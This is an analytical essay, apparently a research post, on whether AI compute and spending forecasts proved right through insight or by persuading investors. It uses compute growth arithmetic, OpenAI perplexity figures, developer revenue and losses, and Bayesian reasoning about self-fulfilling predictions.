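A rough split takes 4.5-fold a year as the total and Aschenbrenner's 35% a year for cheaper computing. For the third factor, EPRI's projection for a single training run (compute up 4.2-fold a year, power up 2.6-fold) leaves about 1.6 for efficiency and longer runs together. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold, runs lengthen by about 15% a year. Spending has to supply the rest:

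4.5 / (1.35 × 1.15) ≈ 2.9

| Source of growth | Growth in one year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on the cluster | 2.9-fold | 71-fold |
| Cheaper computing | 1.35-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Longer runs | 1.15-fold | 1.7-fold |
| All three | 4.5-fold | 410-fold |
| Without the growth in spending | 1.55-fold | 5.8-fold |

If each new cluster cost the same as the last, training compute would still grow by 55% a year, but over four years it would grow about sixfold instead of 410-fold. Under the formula that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a 410-fold increase in compute cuts prediction error by 26%, and a sixfold increase cuts it by 8%. The share of growth that comes from spending is uncertain, mainly because it is unclear how quickly training runs are getting longer. If runs lengthened by 50% a year, compute would roughly double each year without extra spending.

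Of these three factors, persuasion directly affects only spending. Investors' optimism cannot make a chip perform better, although chip sales pay for the design of better chips.

Developers can also spend more on one cluster without spending more overall, by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is running, and that this capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. If frontier runs kept growing at the present 4.5-fold a year, the share used by each run would roughly double annually, reaching almost a fifth after three years and all of the world's capacity after five and a half. That growth therefore cannot last far into the 2030s unless the stock of chips grows faster.

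### What the compute bought

Conversion claims ought to be the fairest test of a forecaster's understanding, because investors' beliefs do not change how well a model predicts text at a given amount of compute. But these claims are hard to score, because developers seldom publish both a model's compute and its error.

OpenAI published the error in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of the company's base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further for particular tasks. OpenAI tested the models on its own program code, which it kept out of the training data. The probabilities in the table assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

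| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next fragment | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful reasoning in steps |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This is a serious problem for anyone who makes conversion claims. The loss falls smoothly, but a forecaster who knew in 2023 that it would reach 0.76 could not have inferred that the model would solve open mathematical problems.

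The scores also do not show how much effective compute OpenAI gained. If the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues applied to this code, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute. But some of the code is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, and OpenAI does not know where the floor is. If the floor were 0.5 and the same exponent applied to the remaining error, the fall would take about 9,000 times the compute. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by three to six orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. Thirty-seven times is 1.6 orders of magnitude and 9,000 times is almost four, so his forecast can look either far behind or on schedule, depending on the floor.

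According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did much later. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and scores then fell quickly during 2026 (lower is better). OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation of its research.

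Some of the flat period may be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores produced the shape of the graph, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer fragments, each fragment would hold more information and be harder to guess. A score of 0.91 would then equal 0.82 by the old count, and a flat line would hide a real gain of 10%. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, newer models might also predict it more easily.

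Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer and reported an error of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's announcement, as thezvi quotes it, does not give the amount of compute this took.

If the flat period is real, OpenAI's products improved from 2023 to 2025 mainly through later stages of training, especially training models to reason in steps before they answer. OpenAI notes that such reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Aschenbrenner called these gains unhobbling and could not quantify them. His forecast of fast progress held up well, but the measurable part of it accounts for less of the progress than his graph implied.

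GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show that a model trained with more compute can be less useful. Epoch AI concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. OpenAI had found post-training methods that beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, and market pressure gave it little time to try them at the larger scale. The scaling laws had held for GPT-4.5, so its withdrawal is evidence only against the assumption that the model with the most compute will be the best product. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute again, so the decrease may be temporary.

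Better algorithms can also let a follower catch up with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. At the central estimate, each unit of compute becomes 2.8 times as effective each year, a smaller gain than came from using more compute over the same period. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow nearly 13-fold a year, close to the tenfold in Aschenbrenner's best guess. Across the confidence interval, the combined growth ranges from about 7-fold to almost 300-fold a year.

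China's DeepSeek, for example, nearly matched OpenAI's best public model with R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took on the order of 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what Anthropic told investors in April 2023 its next model would need. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, it would have fallen about sixfold in the twenty months between Anthropic's pitch and V3's release.

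A short lag between leaders and followers is evidence against the claim that whoever spends most will stay far ahead. It is weaker evidence that the leaders' spending is unnecessary, because followers can copy methods that leaders paid to discover and train on the answers of leaders' models.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement. The following year, OpenAI reported new mathematical results from its models. Aschenbrenner's boldest claim about what more computing power would make possible, that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, cannot be judged yet. OpenAI says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, but that is some way short of replacing a researcher.

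### Revenue

Aschenbrenner supposed that OpenAI's annualised revenue might reach $10 billion in early 2025. Friar later published year-end figures of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. If growth between them was steady, revenue passed $10 billion around June 2025, only a few months later than he had supposed.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that one large technology company would reach $100 billion of AI revenue by mid-2026 is harder to score, because Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon do not separate AI from their other cloud sales clearly enough to check it. Anthropic sells little except AI, and its second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. If it repeated its third-quarter growth of 47%, it would pass an annual rate of $100 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Aschenbrenner's growth rate, correctly calculated, gives roughly the same date, though he had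 a much larger company in mind.

Audited accounts are more reliable than these annualised rates. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that they show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The audited revenue is well below the $20 billion in Friar's post because she annualised the company's latest sales, while the accounts total sales for the whole year.

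Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the half-year accounts, and the cover of Anthropic's filing states that the SEC has not ruled on whether the filing is accurate. Even so, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports that the company had given prospective investors an early third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, close to the $17.0 billion it later published.

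Claims about revenue have held up much better than critics of the boom expected. *AI in 2030* assumed that AI developers' revenue would triple each year. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's grew almost twelvefold. Claims about profit remain unproven. Anthropic's operating loss shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026, but the company returned to a quarterly loss in the third quarter.

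The sums also remain small compared with spending on construction. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion, while the four largest buyers of data centres spent about $305 billion. The comparison is harsh because the data centres will last many years and serve other customers, but Anthropic is one of the two largest sellers of the AI services they are meant to provide.

### One dollar as investment and then as revenue

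Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how a supplier's investment in its own customer can come back as revenue. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* reports that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in three parts of $5 billion. Suppose that Amazon invests one dollar and Anthropic uses it to rent Amazon's chips:

| Step | Amazon records | Anthropic records | Paid by outside customers |
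|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests $1 | A stake worth $1 | $1 of new capital | $0 |
| Anthropic rents $1 of computing | $1 of revenue | $1 of costs | $0 |

If Amazon invests a dollar in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it at Amazon, adding investment in AI developers to the revenue of AI suppliers counts the same dollar twice. Each entry can be correct under accounting rules. But it is a mistake to treat this revenue as a sign that customers want AI, because Amazon supplied the money and will lose it if Anthropic's shares become worthless.

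A dollar that a bank pays for Claude through its Amazon account is different because it comes from outside. In *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙 cites a Reuters calculation that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each such dollar in 2025. Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this treatment inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require this treatment because it is the main party to the sale.

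For 2025 the fees were only about $351 million, or 8% of revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48% of revenue came through the three cloud companies in the first half of 2026, and that fees to all sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If Anthropic deducted that increase, its revenue would still have grown nearly twelvefold.

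The developers' accounts allow a rough estimate of how much supplier revenue depended on investors. In 2025, OpenAI paid about $17 billion, close to half of its costs, to Microsoft, its largest supplier and a major investor. This was about $4 billion more than OpenAI's revenue, so at least that much had to come from investors, lenders or savings. Anthropic's compute bill exceeded its revenue by $2.7 billion. Across the two companies, at least roughly $7 billion of suppliers' sales depended on money that did not come from customers.

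If both developers instead paid every kind of bill with the same mixture of customers' and investors' money, the figure would be about $15 billion. By comparison, Amazon's cloud business alone was selling about $130 billion a year in late 2025. The strictly circular part was smaller still, because many of the investors, such as SoftBank, were not the suppliers being paid. Circular money was therefore a modest share of the big cloud companies' sales in 2025, but a large share of what they earned from AI developers.

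Anthropic relied less on outside funding in the first half of 2026, when its operating loss was only 4% of revenue and customers covered nearly all its costs. Its newest deals could increase that reliance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that notes from the chip company Broadcom pay Anthropic's rent for chips, and that the 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. The $42 billion is more than Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. If it borrowed the whole sum at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

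Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Funding that depends partly on sales is better evidence of demand than an unconditional investment. But Anthropic then loses money for compute if its revenue forecast proves too high, which is when it would need the money most.

### The case that the forecasters saw a real trend

People who think the forecasters only described the trend, without influencing it, can cite the long history in *AI in 2030*. If training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the trend was about eight years old when Amodei and Hernandez published their chart and fourteen when Aschenbrenner published his essay, so neither could have started it. If published forecasts had greatly increased spending, training compute should also have grown faster after they appeared, but Epoch AI finds roughly the same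 growth rate over the whole period.

The researchers examined investment, data, chips and electricity, and found no compelling reason why any of them would stop the growth before 2030. They project training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, on clusters that cost about $200 billion. Their claims about turning compute into ability cover only abilities at which models are already improving, and they decline to predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task. The measured scaling laws and the revenue of 2025 and 2026 strengthen their case, because neither depends on anyone believing a forecast.

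Steady growth in compute does not settle whether forecasts affect investment, however, because each year of growth costs more than the last. A developer that spends $1 million on a cluster can triple that sum without convincing anyone else, but one that spends $10 billion has to convince lenders, suppliers and a utility. Persuasion could therefore have become important only recently, and its effect would then be to keep compute growing at the same rate rather than to speed it up.

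The argument in *AI in 2030* also involves some feedback between forecasts and investment. Its forecast of compute holds as long as investment keeps growing, and one reason it gives to expect that growth is that forecasts of future abilities make the investment look worthwhile. Google DeepMind, whose parent company spends about $200 billion a year on these assets, commissioned the paper. *AI in 2030* cites the 2018 post by Amodei and Hernandez as one precedent for extrapolating trends, but the trend in that post stopped holding soon afterwards.

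### Longer lead times

Epoch AI has also published an argument that growth will slow. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because they do not know what it will earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products and then decide whether to pay for the next. A bold forecast does not guarantee that its author can raise the money. Investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Altman sought up to $7 trillion in early 2024.

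Larger expansions of computing power take longer. A developer can rent $30 million of computing almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. An investment of $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

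It applied this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing its stock 2.2-fold a year. Reaching $1 trillion would take a 67-fold increase. At that growth rate, OpenAI would get there around 2030, but the accumulated delays move the date to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers can devote a larger share of their existing chips to training.

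Spending has not slowed so far. The four companies' capital expenditure rose 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and would grow 2.2-fold in a year if that pace continued. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, more than three times its total investment for 2026. Epoch AI acknowledged that builders can sometimes move faster, noting that xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days.

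However, the late deliveries to Microsoft suggest that lead times may matter more for construction than for budgets. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional computing capacity that Google and others will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

That agreement fits Epoch AI's estimate of long waits but not its assumption about how investors will behave. A company that orders chips for 2031 has to do so before it knows what the chips of 2028 will earn, so it has to rely on a forecast. The longer the lead time, the more of its spending it has to base on that forecast.

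## What a partly self-fulfilling forecast is worth as evidence

Companies that order chips because of a forecast make that forecast more likely to come true. When a spending forecast proves correct, its author may have understood AI, or may only have persuaded people to spend. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, gives a way to work out how much credit the author deserves.

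### Bayes' rule with and without feedback

A reader who wants to apply the rule has to estimate how likely a well-informed forecaster was to be right, and how likely an uninformed one was to be right anyway. The ratio of these probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. After a correct forecast, the reader multiplies the odds that the forecaster is informed by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(correct if informed) / P(correct if uninformed)

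The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They assume that the reader starts with even odds.

| | Correct if informed | Correct if uninformed | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "informed" after a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |
| Strong feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |

Without feedback from forecasts to investment, an uninformed forecaster is rarely right, so a correct forecast is good evidence that the forecaster was informed. With strong feedback, investors move their spending towards whatever figure they read, and an uninformed forecaster is right more often than not. A correct forecast then adds only seven percentage points to the reader's estimate of the probability that the forecaster was informed. An incorrect forecast lowers that estimate by about the same amount with or without feedback.

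When a forecast strongly helps to bring about its own outcome, it takes about six independent correct forecasts to provide as much evidence as one correct forecast that had no such influence. Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2026 of investment, cluster size and electricity use do not count as independent, because the same spending largely determines all three outcomes.

A reader may not know whether feedback was strong. If strong feedback and no feedback seem equally likely, the probabilities of a hit average 0.7 and 0.35, and a hit raises belief in the forecaster to 67%. A hit also raises the chance that feedback was strong from 50% to 67%, because forecasts of both kinds come true more often when people act on them.

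### How publication changes the evidence

Philosophers call a prediction "reflexive" if making it public affects whether it comes true. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) sets out four conditions that the philosopher Roger Buck proposed in 1963: (1) the prediction would have turned out differently if its author had kept it private (or, for a private prediction, published it); (2) people would not have formed the relevant beliefs without the publication; (3) they believed the prediction and acted on it; and (4) something about the publication or its effects was abnormal or unexpected. In Buck's main example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat, farmers plant other crops, and the glut never comes.

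Forecasts of AI spending may not meet these conditions, because executives could have formed the same beliefs without them, and some investors expect the forecasts to influence spending. Harel also argues that people must react to what a prediction claims. In his example, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors report on the prediction because it seems topical, without believing or disbelieving it, and their reports make it come true.

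Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, asks what a reflexive prediction can prove. His first case is like Merton's bank, but with the rumour replaced by an economist's prediction, based on a worthless theory, that Smith's bank will collapse. If publishing the prediction guarantees the collapse, the bank fails whether the theory is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is exactly one and the failure is no evidence about the theory.

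Publishing a forecast usually only makes the outcome more or less likely, and Kopec shows that this can make a correct forecast weaker or stronger evidence for the hypothesis behind it. In his example, three people, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. The table shows what happens if the voters hear the prediction.

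| Effect of the announcement | X wins if the hypothesis is true | X wins if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X regardless | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C vote for X only if A does not | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| B and C vote for X only if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

Investors could behave in any of these ways. Those who fund every confident forecast resemble B in the second row, and they weaken the evidence. Those who check the technology first, and invest only if the forecaster is right about it, make a hit better evidence than it would have been without publication. The case in the third row is less intuitive, but it could arise if better algorithms failed to appear and developers bought extra chips to compensate. The spending forecast would then come true partly because its author was wrong about the technology.

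### Spending, capability and revenue

The strong-feedback numbers fit input claims best, since people decide how much to spend. A conversion claim is closer to the case without feedback, provided that it states an amount of compute. If it gives only a date, it combines two things:

P(ability by the date) = P(compute by the date) × P(ability, given that compute)

Suppose that the forecasts raise the chance of the compute arriving on time from 30% to 90%, and that the chance of AI gaining the predicted ability with that compute stays at 50%. The chance of AI gaining the ability by the forecast date then rises from 15% to 45%. The forecast has become three times as likely to come true, although nothing about the technology has changed.

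Claims that the investment will pay off fall in between. Suppliers can invest in a customer that then buys from them, but it is harder to persuade outside customers to pay for a product year after year. Suppose an informed forecaster had a 70% chance of being right about revenue and an uninformed one had a 30% chance. If we initially thought a forecaster was equally likely to be either, a correct forecast would raise the probability that they were informed from 50% to 70%. Lasting profit would be a better test, but AI developers have not earned it yet.

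A correct spending forecast adds little support to the capability forecast published with it, because understanding investors is different from understanding neural networks. Suppose that 60% of forecasters who understand spending also understand capability, compared with 40% of those who do not. If the forecast did not influence spending, its success raises the probability that the forecaster understands capability from 50% to 57%. If it strongly influenced spending, the probability rises only to 51%. The success would count for more only if the same knowledge produced both forecasts.

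### Forecasters who foresaw the response

A defender of the forecasters could reply that anyone who correctly predicts how the public will react has shown real knowledge. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to understand the market's response in order to publish a figure that stays correct, and few people could do that.

A forecaster deserves credit for understanding investors. But one who knows that investors will fund almost any confidently presented chart can predict spending accurately without knowing what the chips will do. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a surge in investment was about how people would respond to AI models, not to his essay.

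Forecasters who claim to have foreseen the effect of their own work could show it by recording in advance how much spending they expect if they publish and how much they expect if they don't. Only the figure for the choice they make can be checked, but recording both would at least commit them to an estimate of their influence.

### Evidence that persuaded forecasters and investors

Another reply is that investors believed the forecasts because the evidence was good. In that case, the measured benefits of scale caused both the forecasts and the spending, and the forecasts caused little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) takes this view in passing, attributing companies' exponential increase in compute spending to these measured benefits. The blog post *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006) argues more generally, against MacKenzie, that theories affect reality only within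 the limits of what they explain.

The general version of this reply is too strong. Smith's bank fails because of a worthless theory, and the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days influenced telecoms companies after it had stopped being true. But the reply is plausible as an account of AI investment, because the scaling measurements came before most of the spending, and the companies that spent most had engineers who could repeat the measurements.

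If this is right, the forecasters did not create their own success, but they still deserve little credit for a correct forecast. Anyone who plotted the same public measurements would have been right about as often. Readers also risk counting the same evidence several times. Suppose that the scaling measurements favour a claim about AI by four to one, which raises its probability from 50% to 80%. If the forecasts and the spending both follow from those measurements, the probability should stay at 80%. A reader who treats all three as independent evidence of equal strength gets odds of 64 to one, or 98%.

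Spending provides new evidence when it reflects results that outsiders have not seen, as when a developer invests its own money after a private test. But Flynn and Sastry found that optimistic companies' sales forecasts were more likely to prove too high, so the signal is noisy.

The evidence that forecasters and investors share also has weaknesses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 survey which found that estimates of scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those based on small models are unreliable. Yet developers planning a model larger than any that exists have to extrapolate from smaller ones. If their estimates share an error, forecasters and investors can all be wrong in the same way, and no one could tell from the fact that they agree.

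### Forecasts that are useful because people believe them

Some readers only need to know what will happen. A company that makes cooling equipment has to estimate next year's orders, and it does not matter to the company whether customers place them because of good evidence or a popular essay. For this purpose, a self-fulfilling forecast can be better than an independent one, because it is more likely to be right.

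The usefulness of a partly self-fulfilling forecast depends on how long the reader needs it to stay true. A cooling company is paid within months, whereas the owner of a new power station needs customers for decades. If people stop believing the forecast, orders may stop, so the owner has to know whether AI will earn enough to keep the data centres open. A large supplier also affects the result by acting on the forecast, so it is poorly placed to judge whether the demand already existed.

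Pandemic models raise a similar question, because a model can be valuable for changing what it describes. In March 2020, a model from Imperial College London projected that Covid-19 patients would need far more critical care beds than Britain had. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes how the government changed its strategy as soon as the modellers' report came out and within days adopted almost all of the measures it recommended. The model may also have affected the form of the scientific advice ministers received and how carefully people avoided one another. The paper compares the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient that smoking and drinking will probably kill him. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody blames the doctor for a bad prediction.

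Van Basshuysen and colleagues conclude that people should judge such models by their effects as well as their accuracy. But they insist that there should be "no wishful modelling", meaning that modellers should not choose assumptions to produce the effects they want. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* warns that once people judge predictions by their consequences, the predictions become expressions of values. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Donal Khosrowi's *Managing Performative Models* (2023) finds serious problems with both praising models for their influence and trying to build the public's response into them.

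Values matter more in judging AI forecasts than pandemic forecasts, because nearly everyone wanted fewer deaths from Covid-19, but people disagree about whether more spending on AI is good. A forecast that brings chipmakers and electricity companies together is useful to them, and perhaps to society, if the data centres turn out to be worth building. Whether they are worth building depends on the conversion and payoff claims, which the forecast's influence on spending does not confirm.

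### The approaches that nobody paid to test

Hao objects that scaling left other ideas short of money. That objection still applies even if larger models become as capable as forecasters predicted, because their success would not show that scaling was the best use of the money.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is deep neural networks. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which these networks do constantly. Most researchers worked on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and suited the programming languages of the time. Neural networks became practical only in the 2000s, when researchers began to run them on graphics chips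 designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The same thing could now be happening to other ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips, which designers have optimised for standard neural networks. When she wrote, developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and few companies would pay that for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative to the dominant way of generating text. It also credits this concentration of effort with speeding up work on methods that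 suit current chips.

A popular method can also improve because it is popular. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that once researchers recognise a method, they adapt it to more problems and tune it more carefully. A later comparison with a neglected method reflects years of this extra work as well as the quality of the original idea.

Hooker's recent essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, challenges scaling more directly. According to a summary of the essay, small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. For example, the language model Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Aya has only 4.5% as many parameters, and adds that Hooker found a systematic trend in two years of results from a public leaderboard.

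This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 4.5% of the parameters uses as much compute as the larger one if it trains on 22 times as much data. The smaller models in these comparisons are also newer, so they benefit from better algorithms. Forethought points out that such improvements reduce the compute needed for a given quality, but each further gain still takes exponentially more. New small models can therefore outperform old large ones while new large models remain the best.

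Defenders of scaling have a better reply, which is that the pattern they point to is too old to be the result of recent forecasts. Hooker's own history supports them. Symbolic AI had most of the researchers and its own specialised machines, but it still lost to neural networks, which ran on cheap chips that nobody had designed for them. This happened long before anyone invested billions of dollars in scale. Epoch AI quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

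This is good evidence that neural networks were better than hand-written rules once suitable chips existed. It is weaker evidence about today's choice, which is mostly between different ways of training neural networks. Sutton's rule also supports any general method that makes good use of more compute, not only the one that companies have chosen to scale. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. The history is a reason to favour scaling, but nobody can estimate how strong a reason without funding some of the alternatives for long enough to see whether they succeed.

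### Forecasters with something to gain

Many people who forecast AI progress would profit if others believed them, as Aschenbrenner would from his forecast of Anthropic's revenue. This does not make their forecasts wrong. A stake can even make a forecast more credible if the forecaster has to hold the shares until, say, 2030, because they lose money if it fails. But a forecaster who can sell next week needs only other people to believe the forecast.

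Forecasters with a stake in the outcome may also be less independent of one another than they seem. Hindustan Times reports that Aschenbrenner's fund has shared office space with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI leaders, and Dylan Patel, who runs an influential research firm. People who share an office are likely to exchange information and opinions, so similar forecasts from all three are weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

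Laboratories also pay for research. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, which carries a notice at the front that the views are the authors' own. The notice addresses the worry that the sponsor dictated the conclusions, but a sponsor can also influence the published evidence by choosing which researchers to fund. Suppose ten honest research groups expect compute to grow between twofold and fivefold a year, and a chip company commissions only the group that expects fivefold. The resulting report would be sincere and its disclosure complete, but readers would never see the other nine forecasts. There is no sign that DeepMind chose its researchers this way, but a disclosure notice could not show whether it did.

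Disclosing an author's stake may also change how much a forecast influences spending. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that a prediction has little power to change events if few people hear of it and few of those believe it. If readers trust a forecast less once they know about the stake, the forecast will influence spending less, and its coming true will be better evidence. But some readers may take the stake as a sign of inside knowledge. SharonAI's shares rose after Aschenbrenner's letter even though he runs a fund that trades such shares.

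Critics of scaling can have interests too. Hooker has founded a start-up, which TechCrunch's *Why Cohere's ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race* describes as a bet that progress will need other breakthroughs. A forecaster's motives matter less when outsiders have the data and the forecaster has said in advance what result would prove the forecast wrong.

### Forecasts conditional on compute

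Most of these problems come from comparing a forecast with events it may have influenced. Epidemiologists often avoid this by making conditional projections, which describe what would happen under a stated policy. Because the government had introduced strict measures, the fair way to judge the Imperial College model was to compare actual deaths with the projections that assumed such measures. People who called the model too pessimistic were comparing deaths with its higher projections, which assumed no strict measures.

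An AI forecaster could similarly predict what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do, without giving a date. If investors pay for that compute sooner because of the forecast, the forecast can be tested sooner but is no more likely to be right.

The forecaster must also choose the measure of ability in advance, because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers whose budgets grow exponentially with developers whose budgets stay fixed but who still benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Their comparison uses a later scaling law than Kaplan and colleagues did and counts only the error that training can remove, so halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. In the table, both developers start with a removable error of 100. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year. The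 other developer gets the same growth and also increases its spending 2.9-fold a year.

| Years | Error with a fixed budget | Error with a growing budget | Gap | Growing-budget error as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 66.4 | 47.8 | 18.6 | 72% |
| 4 | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 | 52% |
| 10 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 19% |

The gap in points between the two developers peaks after about three and a half years and then shrinks, which by that measure suggests that extra spending matters less and less. The ratio of their errors keeps moving in the big spender's favor, and after ten years the big spender makes less than a fifth as many errors as the other developer. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI model's work every few hours and wants a higher success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually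 see little difference between the two developers' models. The other wants the model to complete ever longer tasks, whose length has no upper limit, and will always prefer the more expensive model. A forecaster who picks the measure after seeing the results could claim success either way.

Developers with fixed budgets also give a rough idea of what would have happened without the extra spending, though they benefit from methods that the big spenders paid to discover.

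Conditional forecasts do not remove feedback completely. The Imperial College model included an estimate of how much people would reduce their contacts under social distancing, and publicity about the model may have changed how much they actually did. In AI, money attracted by a forecast pays for research into better algorithms, which make models trained with the same compute more capable. A forecaster can limit this problem by making separate predictions for existing and improved algorithms. But testing the first prediction would require training a model with the old algorithms, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

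### Unpublished forecasts and outside shocks

Another way to remove a forecast's influence is to leave it sealed with an independent organisation until the outcome is known. The organisation would have to reveal every prediction it held, because otherwise a forecaster could deposit twenty and publicise only the one that came true. Other people's published forecasts could still influence investment, so this method can test whether one forecaster can predict the boom, but not whether forecasts in general helped to cause it.

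Companies' internal forecasts are a poor substitute for sealed ones, at least for predicting spending, because a company that budgets according to its own forecast makes it come true more directly than an essay could. Sealing a forecast that contains a warning may also be wrong. *Performative Paternalism* asks whether an economist who foresees a bank run should keep quiet or has a duty to tell the public.

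Researchers could measure the influence of publication by showing a forecast to randomly chosen decision-makers and comparing their later investment with that of others who weren't shown it. Nobody can do this for world investment, but it might work for smaller decisions. For example, researchers could send a forecast of data-centre demand to a random half of a large group of local suppliers. This would estimate how much those suppliers rely on published forecasts, although large cloud companies might respond differently.

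Accidents can sometimes serve as natural experiments. If a factory fire delays one developer's chips but not another's, the resulting difference in compute does not depend on what either developer expected from AI. Researchers could then compare the models they train. A backer who withdraws because of property losses would create a similar difference in funding.

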